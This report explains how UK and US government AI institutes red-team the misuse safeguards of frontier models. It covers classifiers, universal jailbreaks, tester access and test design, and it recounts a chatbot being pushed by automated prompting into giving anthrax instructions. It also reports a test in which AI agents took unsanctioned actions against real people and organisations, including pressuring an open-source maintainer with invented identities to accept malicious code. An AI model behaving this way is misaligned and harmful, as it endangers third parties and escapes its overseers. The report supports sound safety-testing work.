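# How government AI institutes test the safeguards of frontier AI systems

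## Misuse safeguards, jailbreaks and the government teams that test them

A misuse safeguard is a technical measure that stops users from getting harmful information or actions out of an AI system. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers add these safeguards to their frontier systems (the most capable current general-purpose models) because a model capable enough in biology or programming to help a student can also help someone make a weapon or break into a company's network. Since 2023, a few governments have employed technical staff to test how well these safeguards work. The staff try to get past the safeguards as an attacker would, a practice called red-teaming. They record how much effort it took and report their findings to the developer and to officials.

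The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have the fullest public records of these government bodies. UK AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, and CAISI is the successor to the US AI Safety Institute.

In May 2026 The Indian Express carried a New York Times account of a session at the UK institute. Four specialists asked a chatbot in various ways for the ingredients of weaponised anthrax, and it refused. They then used their own program to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment, and instructions. The newspaper agreed not to name the system.

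### The layers of protection in a deployed system

The refusal at the start of that session came from the innermost layer, refusal training. A large language model first learns from an enormous body of text, which includes chemistry, virology and accounts of how computer intrusions work. At that stage it will continue almost any text, harmful or not. In refusal training, developers train it further on examples of good conduct, including harmful requests that it should decline. The finished model tends to decline requests that resemble those in its training, rather than checking them against a list of banned subjects. It may therefore answer a harmful request in an unfamiliar form, or refuse a harmless one that contains alarming words. Developers can also keep a version of the model that never went through refusal training, called a helpful-only model, which shows what the system can do when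 it doesn't refuse.

Developers surround the main model with safety classifiers, which are separate models that read inputs or outputs and block or flag harmful ones. An input classifier checks the user's message before the main model answers it, and an output classifier checks the answer, sometimes while the main model is still writing it. An attacker therefore needs wording that gets past the input classifier and still persuades the main model to cooperate, and the resulting answer must get past the output classifier. Setting a stricter threshold causes more false alarms, which block legitimate users such as biology students and security engineers.

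In the conference talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the UK institute's red team, credited recent gains in robustness to developers' investment in classifiers and extra robustness training, and much less to models becoming smarter. He added that developers concentrate this investment on a narrow set of subjects. On one model, his team needed about five hours to bypass the safeguards on the biological requests that the developer had chosen to guard most heavily, and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. A screenshot of a chatbot being abusive is therefore very weak evidence of how well it protects information on pathogens.

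Developers can also apply safeguards to users rather than to individual messages. They can ask for proof of identity or employment before opening sensitive functions, look across many conversations for patterns that no single message would reveal, and close the accounts of people who keep trying to get around the safeguards. These measures don't make the model harder to fool, but they make the failed attempts that usually come before a successful one a bigger setback. How much bigger depends on how easily a banned user can open another account.

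The last layer is repair after release. A developer learns of a way past its safeguards from its own monitoring, government testers, independent researchers or a bypass bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report such weaknesses. It then retrains a classifier or the model, or changes the access rules. The harm a fault can do depends partly on how long it goes unfixed, so people in this field borrow from computer security, which has a long history of reporting and patching faults. Davies told the New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and report back.

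All of this applies only when the developer runs the model on its own servers. When a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run a copy. Users can leave out the developer's classifiers, account checks and later fixes, and a user with some skill can train the model to stop refusing requests. Davies reported much less progress on safeguards for such models than for closed ones.

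### Jailbreaks, and why one that works everywhere matters most

A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that makes a system answer requests its safeguards should block. It can be anything from an odd phrasing that works once to a procedure that took a specialist weeks. A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works across a range of harmful requests on a given system. Davies compares it to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information, in contrast to a one-off case in which a model produced something toxic.

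Universal jailbreaks get this emphasis because serious harmful projects take many steps. If someone without training starts a project that raises a hundred questions, and each needs its own jailbreak that takes an hour of trial and error, the work takes a hundred hours. Most of the attempts fail, and each failure gives the classifiers and account monitoring another chance to detect the misuse. With a universal jailbreak that took seven hours to find (roughly what Davies's team needed on the better defended of two models he described), the same person could ask all hundred questions with little more effort than a hundred ordinary questions would take. Many of the questions also can't be written in advance, because they concern whatever went wrong the day before, so a jailbreak that works only on requests already tried is of little use for them. A universal jailbreak can also be passed on to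 people who lack the skill to find one.

This reasoning fits weapons development and long intrusions into computer networks, where a single answer helps little. It fits less well when the harm can come from a single output, such as a convincing fraudulent letter or an abusive image. A system that resists universal jailbreaks may still produce many such outputs.

To test whether a jailbreak is universal, testers need a request set, a fixed list of harmful requests on which they try and score it. Without one, they can't tell a method that works broadly from one that succeeded by luck. They use the request set to calculate the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of requests, on which an attack obtains the forbidden output. The other common measure is expert time to jailbreak, the working time a skilled red-teamer needs to find a universal jailbreak. Davies himself calls time a rough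 metric.

### What a model can do, and how hard it is to reach

Government institutes run two kinds of test that newspapers tend to confuse. Capability tests measure what a model can do, while safeguard tests measure how hard it is for a user to access those capabilities. The UK institute has run both kinds on hacking. For a capability test, it checked whether models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human 20 hours, according to the New York Times. For a safeguard test, its red team worked on the safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT until the chatbot gave out hacking tips, which took about six hours.

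Capability tests and safeguard tests need opposite conditions. A refusal spoils a capability test because a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that does not know the answer. Eastern Eye, in *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, reported in August 2026 that the institute's researchers deliberately remove many of the restrictions found in public versions before running such tests. In a safeguard test, the protections stay in place because they are what is being tested.

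Neither result means much alone. A model with no dangerous knowledge is safe even without safeguards, while a very capable model whose safeguards can be broken in ten minutes is little better than an unprotected one against a determined attacker. Uplift, the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from using the AI system, is what ultimately matters, and it depends on both capability and safeguards. In the anthrax session, the chatbot's eventual answer showed a weakness in its safeguards.判断 whether the recipe would have worked is a question about capability, and settling it requires people who know microbiology. Developers and testers can combine the two kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough in a stated use.

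### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce and became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park AI safety summit in November 2023, according to the UK government's page on *Nate Burnikell*, one of its early staff. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created it, had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street that year. He later told the New York Times that the pace of development had surprised even them. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government claimed that no other state had yet set up a public body to work on the safety of advanced AI. The institute's task was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances.

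When the institute's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, joined the government in June 2023, the ministry in charge, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), had only one AI researcher. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Safeguards were already one of its four areas of testing, alongside cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, and autonomous systems, and its first published round of tests had found that even basic jailbreaks worked.

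The institute later adopted the word "security" in its name. Peter Kyle (2025), then the responsible minister, wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The change made little difference to the people testing safeguards, because they had studied weapons and cyber attacks from the start.

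The government dissolved DSIT on 22 July 2026 and shared out its functions. The Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of British government, took over responsibility for the institute, AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector. It set out these changes in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The same reorganisation gave the prime minister an AI Taskforce for overall strategy, which is separate from the institute.

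The institute's leadership has also changed. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, replaced Oliver Ilott as head in the autumn of 2025, as Transformer reported in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026. Henry de Zoete succeeded him, and Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete was the prime minister's adviser on AI until July 2024 and led the work of setting up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's page *Henry de Zoete*. Jade Leung, chief technology officer since May 2024, was also serving as the prime minister's AI adviser when the New York Times visited.

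The group that tests safeguards started as the Safeguards Analysis Team. The AI Security Institute now files its work under "Red Team", and every entry in its list of posts on safeguards, back to February 2025, carries that label. MATS, in its profile *Xander Davies*, gives Davies both descriptions at once, as "Safeguards Team Lead" and as the person who leads the Red Teaming group. (MATS is a training programme for AI safety researchers.)

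The new label covers a wider job. In the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice, the Red Team has three sub-teams:

- Misuse stress-tests the safeguards on dangerous capabilities, looks for new kinds of attack and builds automated attack tools. This is the old safeguards work.
- Alignment looks for models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, for instance by sabotaging research or trying to copy themselves out of a company's systems.
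- Control tests the measures, such as monitoring, that developers use to keep an AI system from doing harm.

In the first, the possible source of harm is the user, and in the last two it is the model itself. The institute's published work has shifted towards risks from the model. Only one of the eight posts it listed between November 2025 and November 2026, on an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks, is mainly about misuse safeguards. The six posts before those were mostly about safeguards and how to evaluate them. This doesn't show that misuse testing has stopped, because the Misuse sub-team reports its findings directly to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and officials, and the institute keeps much of its research private.

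The New York Times described the AI Security Institute's roughly 100 employees as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. In October 2026, the institute claimed on its home page to have over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Davies studied computer science at Harvard and is working on a doctorate at Oxford under Yarin Gal, whom the institute listed in 2024 as one of its research directors.

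Pay is the persistent difficulty. Most offers on the Red Team fall between £65,000 and £145,000, and the institute reaches the upper figure by adding a "technical allowance" of about £70,000 to a base salary of about £75,000. That is generous for the civil service but small compared with the multimillion-dollar packages that, according to the New York Times, many of the staff gave up. The gap also means that people move between the companies and the institute that tests them. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after he joined the institute.

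Published funding figures do not all count the same thing. The New York Times reported £360 million (about $480 million) in government backing, while a columnist in Mint's *AI oversight* gave £240 million awarded in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. The government announced an additional £120 million on 24 October 2026, according to The Straits Times's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and the chancellor included it in his Budget a few days later. The addition would cover nearly two years of running costs at the columnist's annual figure. The same Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents act out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

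The institute has no regulatory power, so it cannot approve or ban a model. Its access to unreleased systems depends on voluntary agreements, and its researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models. It can, however, find problems that a developer may prefer to fix before release, and it has ready access to ministers.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

President Biden's administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In his statement, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The Investing News Network called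 the change a sharp departure in *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

By November 2026 the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The likely reason is a late-September executive order that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as TechRadar reported in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. For now the order defines the new term as the technologies that federal law already calls AI, so the new name does not by itself change what the centre tests. Nearly all of the centre's published work appeared under the name CAISI.

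CAISI's mandate, as set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, puts security first. The centre is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also evaluates foreign adversaries' systems, looks for backdoors in them, and argues abroad on behalf of the United States against regulation the administration considers unnecessary. The same small office is therefore the industry's main contact in government, evaluates its products and helps to promote them. The five focus areas that NIST (2026) presented for CAISI in March of that year included the spread of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment and protection from adversaries, but none of the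 five named misuse safeguards.

The institutes are also interested in the security of AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user by browsing, running programs or sending messages. Agents can be hijacked, an attack that ordinary chatbots hardly face. The attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that it acts against its user. Safeguards against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, may do nothing to prevent hijacking. NIST's notices for 2026 include a joint exercise with UK AISI and an initiative to ensure that the next generation of AI can act securely on behalf of its users.

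The centre does this on $10 million a year. It received the same sum in each of the two previous years, FedScoop reported in July 2026 in *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to establish the centre permanently in law and give it $20 million a year, told the hearing that it needed closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that it could use more money and said that people with the right skills easily earn more in the private sector.

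Estimates of the resource gap between CAISI and the UK institute vary. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gave the UK institute almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), put CAISI's allocation at about one-eighth of the British budget. The Mint columnist's £66 million for the UK institute is nearly nine times the American figure at the New York Times's exchange rate. All of these gaps are large, given that most of the companies involved are American.

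Transformer rates the centre's technical staff among the strongest in Washington and does not attribute the problem to a lack of talent. The centre's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. But the article found a difference in system cards, where developers report the tests and safeguards of their released models. The cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because developers decide what goes into a system card and may leave out faults that government testers reported.

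In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, who had worked for Anthropic, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, was acting head. In November the centre still had no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead the centre to soften its findings, while others think closeness to the president might bring it money and attention.

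The centre has probably not stopped publishing altogether, although the Associated Press also wrote that it had stopped publishing its research, and Transformer dated a halt in its model assessments to June. In November, NIST's page for the centre still displayed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and the centre had just issued guidance under its new name on preparing for incidents in training and evaluation. The loss of public assessments of American systems is clearer.

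Like its British counterpart, the centre has no power to make a company act. Transformer noted that neither federal agencies nor the AI companies have any legal duty to listen to it.

### Other institutes

Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, and the European Commission has its AI Office. It is hard to find safeguard tests that any of them has run alone with a public method and result. Most of the documented activity is cooperation. In May 2026 Britain and Australia agreed that their institutes would share information on frontier capabilities, work on good practice in evaluation and exchange staff, according to DSIT's announcement, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The institutes also meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has published a list of key practices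 and open questions for measuring and evaluating AI systems. The list offers guidance on testing but does not assess any particular system's safeguards.

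## Access to the system and the conditions of testing

Government testers can attack a chatbot through an ordinary account. UK AISI and CAISI usually want more access, and developers have given them unreleased versions, versions with some protections switched off, and documents that explain how the protections work. These conditions affect how to interpret a result. If a red team that can see the classifiers' scores takes six hours to find a jailbreak, an equally skilled outsider who sees only refusals will probably take longer.

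### What testers can learn at each level of access

Testers who use the public product can find out whether an attacker could currently get past all of its safeguards, with refusal training, classifiers and account checks working together. They learn much less from a failed attempt, because they see only a refusal or an error message and have to guess which safeguard stopped them. The developer may also close their accounts partway through testing. Because the product is already on sale, other people can exploit any weakness the testers find until the developer fixes it.

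Testers who receive a pre-release checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during its development, can look for faults while the developer still has time to fix them. If the developer also supplies the planned classifiers, they can test something close to the future product. Their results may not hold for the released version, because the developer goes on training the model and adjusting its safeguards. The launch date also limits the time for testing. If testers find no jailbreak in a week, the safeguards may be strong, or a week may have been too short to find one.

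Testers need versions of the system with single safeguards switched off to find out what each layer contributes. Suppose an attack fails against the full system but succeeds once the developer turns off the output classifier. The testers then know that the attack got past refusal training and the input classifier, and that only the output classifier stopped it. Extra layers help most when they fail on different inputs. If an attack gets past each of two layers one time in ten, and the failures are unrelated, it gets past both one time in a hundred. If the same wording gets past both layers, the figure is closer to one in ten. Testers still have to attack the whole system, because wording that works on one layer may fail at the next.

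Developers can also switch off account bans for a red team. The team can then keep testing after hundreds of flagged messages, but it has to count the flags to judge how soon a real attacker would have been banned.

A helpful-only model shows what an attacker could gain if every safeguard failed. Testers can also use its answers as a standard for scoring. If a jailbroken model gives a much worse answer than the helpful-only version, the attack itself has probably damaged the answer. Testing the helpful-only version does not show how hard it is to get the information from the real product.

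Live classifier scores help testers find ways past a classifier by showing how close each attempt came, so they can focus on the weak spots. Without the scores, testers can't tell a near miss from an attempt that came nowhere close. But testers who use the scores still don't know how long an attacker without them would need.

Internal policies and design documents give testers more basic information. A content policy shows them what the developer means to block, so they don't report a permitted answer as a failure. Design documents show how the layers fit together and which weaknesses the developer already knows about. Testers still have to check that the running system matches the documents. They also can't tell from a policy alone whether it blocks the right things. A system that perfectly enforces a lax policy would pass a test based on that policy.

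If specialists who know the safeguards' design and can see the scores find no universal jailbreak, that is much stronger evidence of robustness than the same failure by outsiders. A jailbreak they do find is harder to interpret, because it may depend on inside access that no attacker would have.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic provided in 2025

Much of the public detail about access comes from two company posts from 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a collaboration that began in May 2025, when UK AISI started attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse. The work continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and the August release of GPT-5. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models and its internal policy guidance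 on biological misuse. It also showed the testers the chain of thought of its safety monitors, which is the step-by-step reasoning these models write before reaching a verdict. It switched off some protections so that the testers could examine parts of the system separately, and it disabled account bans.

OpenAI acknowledged that real attackers would have none of these advantages. The testers could therefore find some failures that a malicious user would find much harder to reach. By the end of the rapid testing, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find universal attacks on the full system, and it set off many moderation flags while developing them. OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would probably flag anyone who tried the same thing on the public product, and that the person would eventually be banned. That inference is reasonable, but the testers couldn't observe enforcement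 while the bans were off.

In July 2025, CAISI began looking for security faults in ChatGPT Agent. It had already evaluated OpenAI's models for dangerous capabilities for more than a year. Early access to the product helped its team understand the architecture before they attacked the released version.

Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the safety classifiers around its Claude models, and each institute tested them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. In Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company wrote that deeper access had led to more sophisticated discoveries. It picked out four kinds, without ranking them:

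- Prototypes of safeguards, so that testers could find weaknesses before launch.
- Models at several levels of protection, from none to full. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. The helpful-only versions also made it possible to score harmful answers precisely.
- Documents on the design of the safeguards, known vulnerabilities and content policy, down to specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers. With these, testers could go straight to the areas that mattered.
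- Direct access to classifier scores while they worked.

Anthropic also valued sustained contact over single evaluations, and at critical times its staff were in touch with the testers every day. OpenAI's teams met UK AISI roughly once a week. Both companies were describing their own experience, and neither compared red teams that had a given kind of access with teams that lacked it. Their accounts are good evidence that the testers used the access, but weaker evidence of how much each kind of access helped.

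UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies provided the in-depth access the work required, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* also lists training data, but this is probably a mistake, since neither company mentioned it in its own account.

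### Voluntary agreements and confidentiality

The companies provided all of this under voluntary agreements. The British and American institutes also agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. Later that year, they published results from joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

UK AISI has since widened its arrangements. On 11 December 2025 it announced a memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind, a statement of both sides' intentions that normally cannot be enforced in court. On 5 May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft to evaluate high-risk capabilities, test safeguards and study how society can withstand the effects of AI.

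On the same day as the Microsoft announcement in London, the US Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would give CAISI new models before releasing them to the public. The web page with the Commerce Department's announcement was gone within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). People familiar with the matter said in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* that White House officials had told CAISI to remove it while they finished an executive order. In August the White House finalised a framework, also voluntary, for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced American models, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026).

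Access this deep requires confidentiality. A developer's list of known weaknesses would help an attacker as much as a tester, and rival companies have to trust the same institute with their designs. Anthropic gave its documents only to government red-teamers it described as trusted. The public therefore depends on what the institute and the developer choose to publish, and can't check most of it.

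Britain's access to frontier models has become less secure during 2026. In April its institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic then gave American testers, but not UK AISI, access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing it on 1 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* called this the first time that the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access.

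Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico's sources said that the White House had asked both companies to withhold these models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. An American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro published its article. UK AISI tested another recent OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release, so giving American authorities the right to test first need not prevent UK AISI from testing before release. It does leave UK AISI less time to test, and UK AISI has no legal right to any testing time.

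### Can a tester who needs permission be independent?

Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Critics of voluntary testing can reply that the companies still choose their testers. A developer decides which version to hand over, how long the testers have and what they may see, and it can decline the next time. Testers who want to be invited back have a reason to soften a finding or avoid an awkward question, which can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

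Defenders of deep access for government testers point to faults that outsiders would probably have missed. Testers with this access developed a universal jailbreak so effective that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching the single fault. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described settings in the finished product that let harmful material in or out without a check by the moderation system, which testers could not have found by attacking the model alone. AISI argued in 2024 that state evaluators also have national security expertise that private testers lack.

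These examples are good evidence that deep access makes tests more thorough, but a team with deep access can still depend on the company that owns the system. In the institute's favour, it has reported major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and the companies have kept working with it. Outsiders can't see which tests a developer refused or which findings stayed private, so they can't tell how much this dependence limits the institute's work.

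The objection is less straightforward if Politico's sources are right that the American government, rather than an offended company, held up the British tests of the new models in September 2026. A British law giving UK AISI a right of access would remove its need for developers' goodwill, but American companies might then face conflicting demands from the two governments.

### Why the tested version may differ from the released one

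Developers change the system in response to testing. In the 2025 collaboration, UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again, so each result described a version that OpenAI was about to replace. OpenAI also built special configurations for the testers that no customer used. If the last round of changes comes just before launch, nobody outside the company may have tested the exact system that goes on sale. A configuration mistake can cause the same problem, as happened in UK AISI's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

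In capability tests, evaluators deliberately use a system that differs from the public product, so when a newspaper reports that a model completed a simulated attack, the public product might have blocked it.

The released version also changes, sometimes because of the testers' reports, so a measured jailbreak time may be out of date within months. The remedy is to keep testing after release, and government testers found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's safeguards both before and after deployment. To interpret a single result, readers need to know which version the team tested, which safeguards were on and whether the developer changed anything afterwards.

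### The security of the testing itself

In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. This was a capability test of how well agents could attack simulated networks, rather than a jailbreak test. The developers' cyber classifiers were off from the start, so the incident is not evidence of how easily a user could bypass them. It matters for safeguard testing because red teams also work with unreleased models and with versions that lack some protections.

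The test compared two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a security challenge. Seven models made 122 runs in total. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went outside the task in 10 of these runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs. These rates are a poor guide to how often either model would do this elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

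In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

UK AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The agents did not break out of their sandbox, the sealed environment that separates them from the institute's other systems. By contrast, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which a configuration error gave models internet access although they had been told they had none. Those incidents happened in cyber evaluations built by an outside partner.

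UK AISI gave several reasons why the agents misbehaved. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. This is only a partial explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told them not to use the internet against real people. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admitted that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It can't yet say how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

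Monitoring was also weak. The behaviour began on 25 July, but the security team didn't notice it until 28 July, when general monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. OpenAI learned of the incident on 3 August and later planned clearer rules for notifying developers. The institute had already seen one sign that agents could learn a lot about their surroundings. In April it reported that an agent in a sandbox on its research platform had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators.

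After the incident UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It made three changes before resuming, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency:

- Tighter limits on internet access. Staff now have to justify access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default.
- Monitoring during the run, which can flag or block an action outside the task as it happens.
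- A review of how it designs evaluations, including checks that an agent can solve the task by the intended route, and limits set in advance on the damage it could do if it ignores the rules.

On 1 October 2026, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could now resume most of its evaluations. It described the changes as a first phase, with more work to come.

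Developers have also begun to set security conditions for outside testers. Anthropic had paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, but allowed them again at the end of August under new rules. Testers must use hardened sandboxes with no internet access, monitor every run continuously and check whether a task is impossible, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. On 16 October, American agencies issued voluntary practices for handling cyber incidents involving AI. The agencies recommend that operators restrict agents to a short list of approved network connections and route the traffic through a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Anthropic's ban on internet access is stricter than UK AISI's rule, which still permits access when staff can justify it. If Anthropic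 applies the ban to government institutes without exceptions, UK AISI will have to make its cyber tests less realistic to keep its access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

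## Designing a safeguard test

Before a red team starts work, someone has to decide what would count as a failure. A developer who claims only that a model resists misuse can fit almost any result to that claim. In February 2025 UK AISI proposed a more exact procedure in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, a paper for developers based on the institute's experience of testing. The developer takes five steps, according to the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*:

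1. State what the safeguards have to achieve.
2. List the safeguards planned for the released system.
3. Gather and document evidence that they work.
4. Plan how to reassess them regularly.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

The institute also published a short template that turns these steps into concrete questions. A developer who follows all five steps has a written record of the requirement, the attackers it assumed, the safeguards, the evidence and the plan for later checks. The institute hopes that developers will present their results in a standard form so that outside evaluators can compare systems more easily. Both documents are recommendations, and the institute consulted developers while writing them.

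### From a usage policy to a requirement

A usage policy sets rules for users, such as UK AISI's example of a rule against using the model for malicious cyber attacks. A developer can enforce this rule by closing accounts, but the rule doesn't describe how the system should behave when someone ignores it, so a red team has nothing to test. The institute therefore rewrites it as a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. Developers can derive requirements in the same way from their safety frameworks, which outline how they will manage catastrophic risks. Twelve companies published a framework after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

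The rewritten rule is still too absolute to test. A well-funded intelligence agency will probably get past any current safeguard eventually, but the same safeguard may stop a curious teenager. The institute therefore recommends that developers also specify which types of attacker they have in mind and state their assumptions.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies the five steps to an imaginary developer. Three of its six authors, including Davies, worked at UK AISI. Its attacker is a novice who works alone, has little or no experience in the relevant field and has less than $30,000. The paper counts a project as a serious attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

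With this attacker, the rule about hacking becomes much narrower. The safeguards must prevent a person who works alone, with little or no hacking experience and less than $30,000, from getting substantial help with an attack on a company's network over a project of more than two weeks.

Each part of that sentence affects the test. Because the attacker has money, the red team needs a budget too, which it might spend on other AI models or on buying a jailbreak. Because the project lasts for weeks, an afternoon of failed attempts by the red team shows very little. The testers define "substantial help" by writing a request set. The developer also has to decide how much risk it will accept, since no test can show that the risk is zero.

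An attacker's skill at hacking is separate from their skill at evading safeguards. A novice hacker may be good at jailbreaking, or may find a working jailbreak on the internet. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red-teamers who are better at evading safeguards than the average novice attacker. If these red-teamers fail, a less skilled attacker will probably fail too.

Other attackers call for other tests. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, offers three illustrative attackers for chemical and biological weapons, none of them working for a state:

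- an organised violent group with several members, some funding and perhaps access to facilities
- an individual with advanced scientific training, such as a doctorate in a relevant field
- a lone actor or small group with limited expertise and resources

The guide suggests rating each attacker's scientific expertise, available time, ability to get materials, and ability to use AI models, including getting around their safeguards. A trained scientist may need only two or three answers that a novice would not know to ask for. A system could therefore meet its requirement for novices but fail it for scientists.

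Academic red-teaming often lacks this first step. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argued that researchers should test against clear product safety specifications before abstract social biases or ethical principles, and that they should make more realistic assumptions about attackers. Wang and Knight work at Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers.

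### System, access and maintenance safeguards

In the second step, the developer lists the safeguards it plans to use. UK AISI sorts them into three groups. System safeguards stop people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Access safeguards keep attackers from using the system at all. Maintenance safeguards make sure the other two kinds keep working.

Clymer and colleagues describe an imaginary developer that protects its system with refusal training and classifiers. It controls access with identity checks and account bans, and its staff report the worst cases to the authorities. To maintain these safeguards, it pays for reports of jailbreaks, buys jailbreaks on black markets when a novice could afford them, and retrains the model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks.

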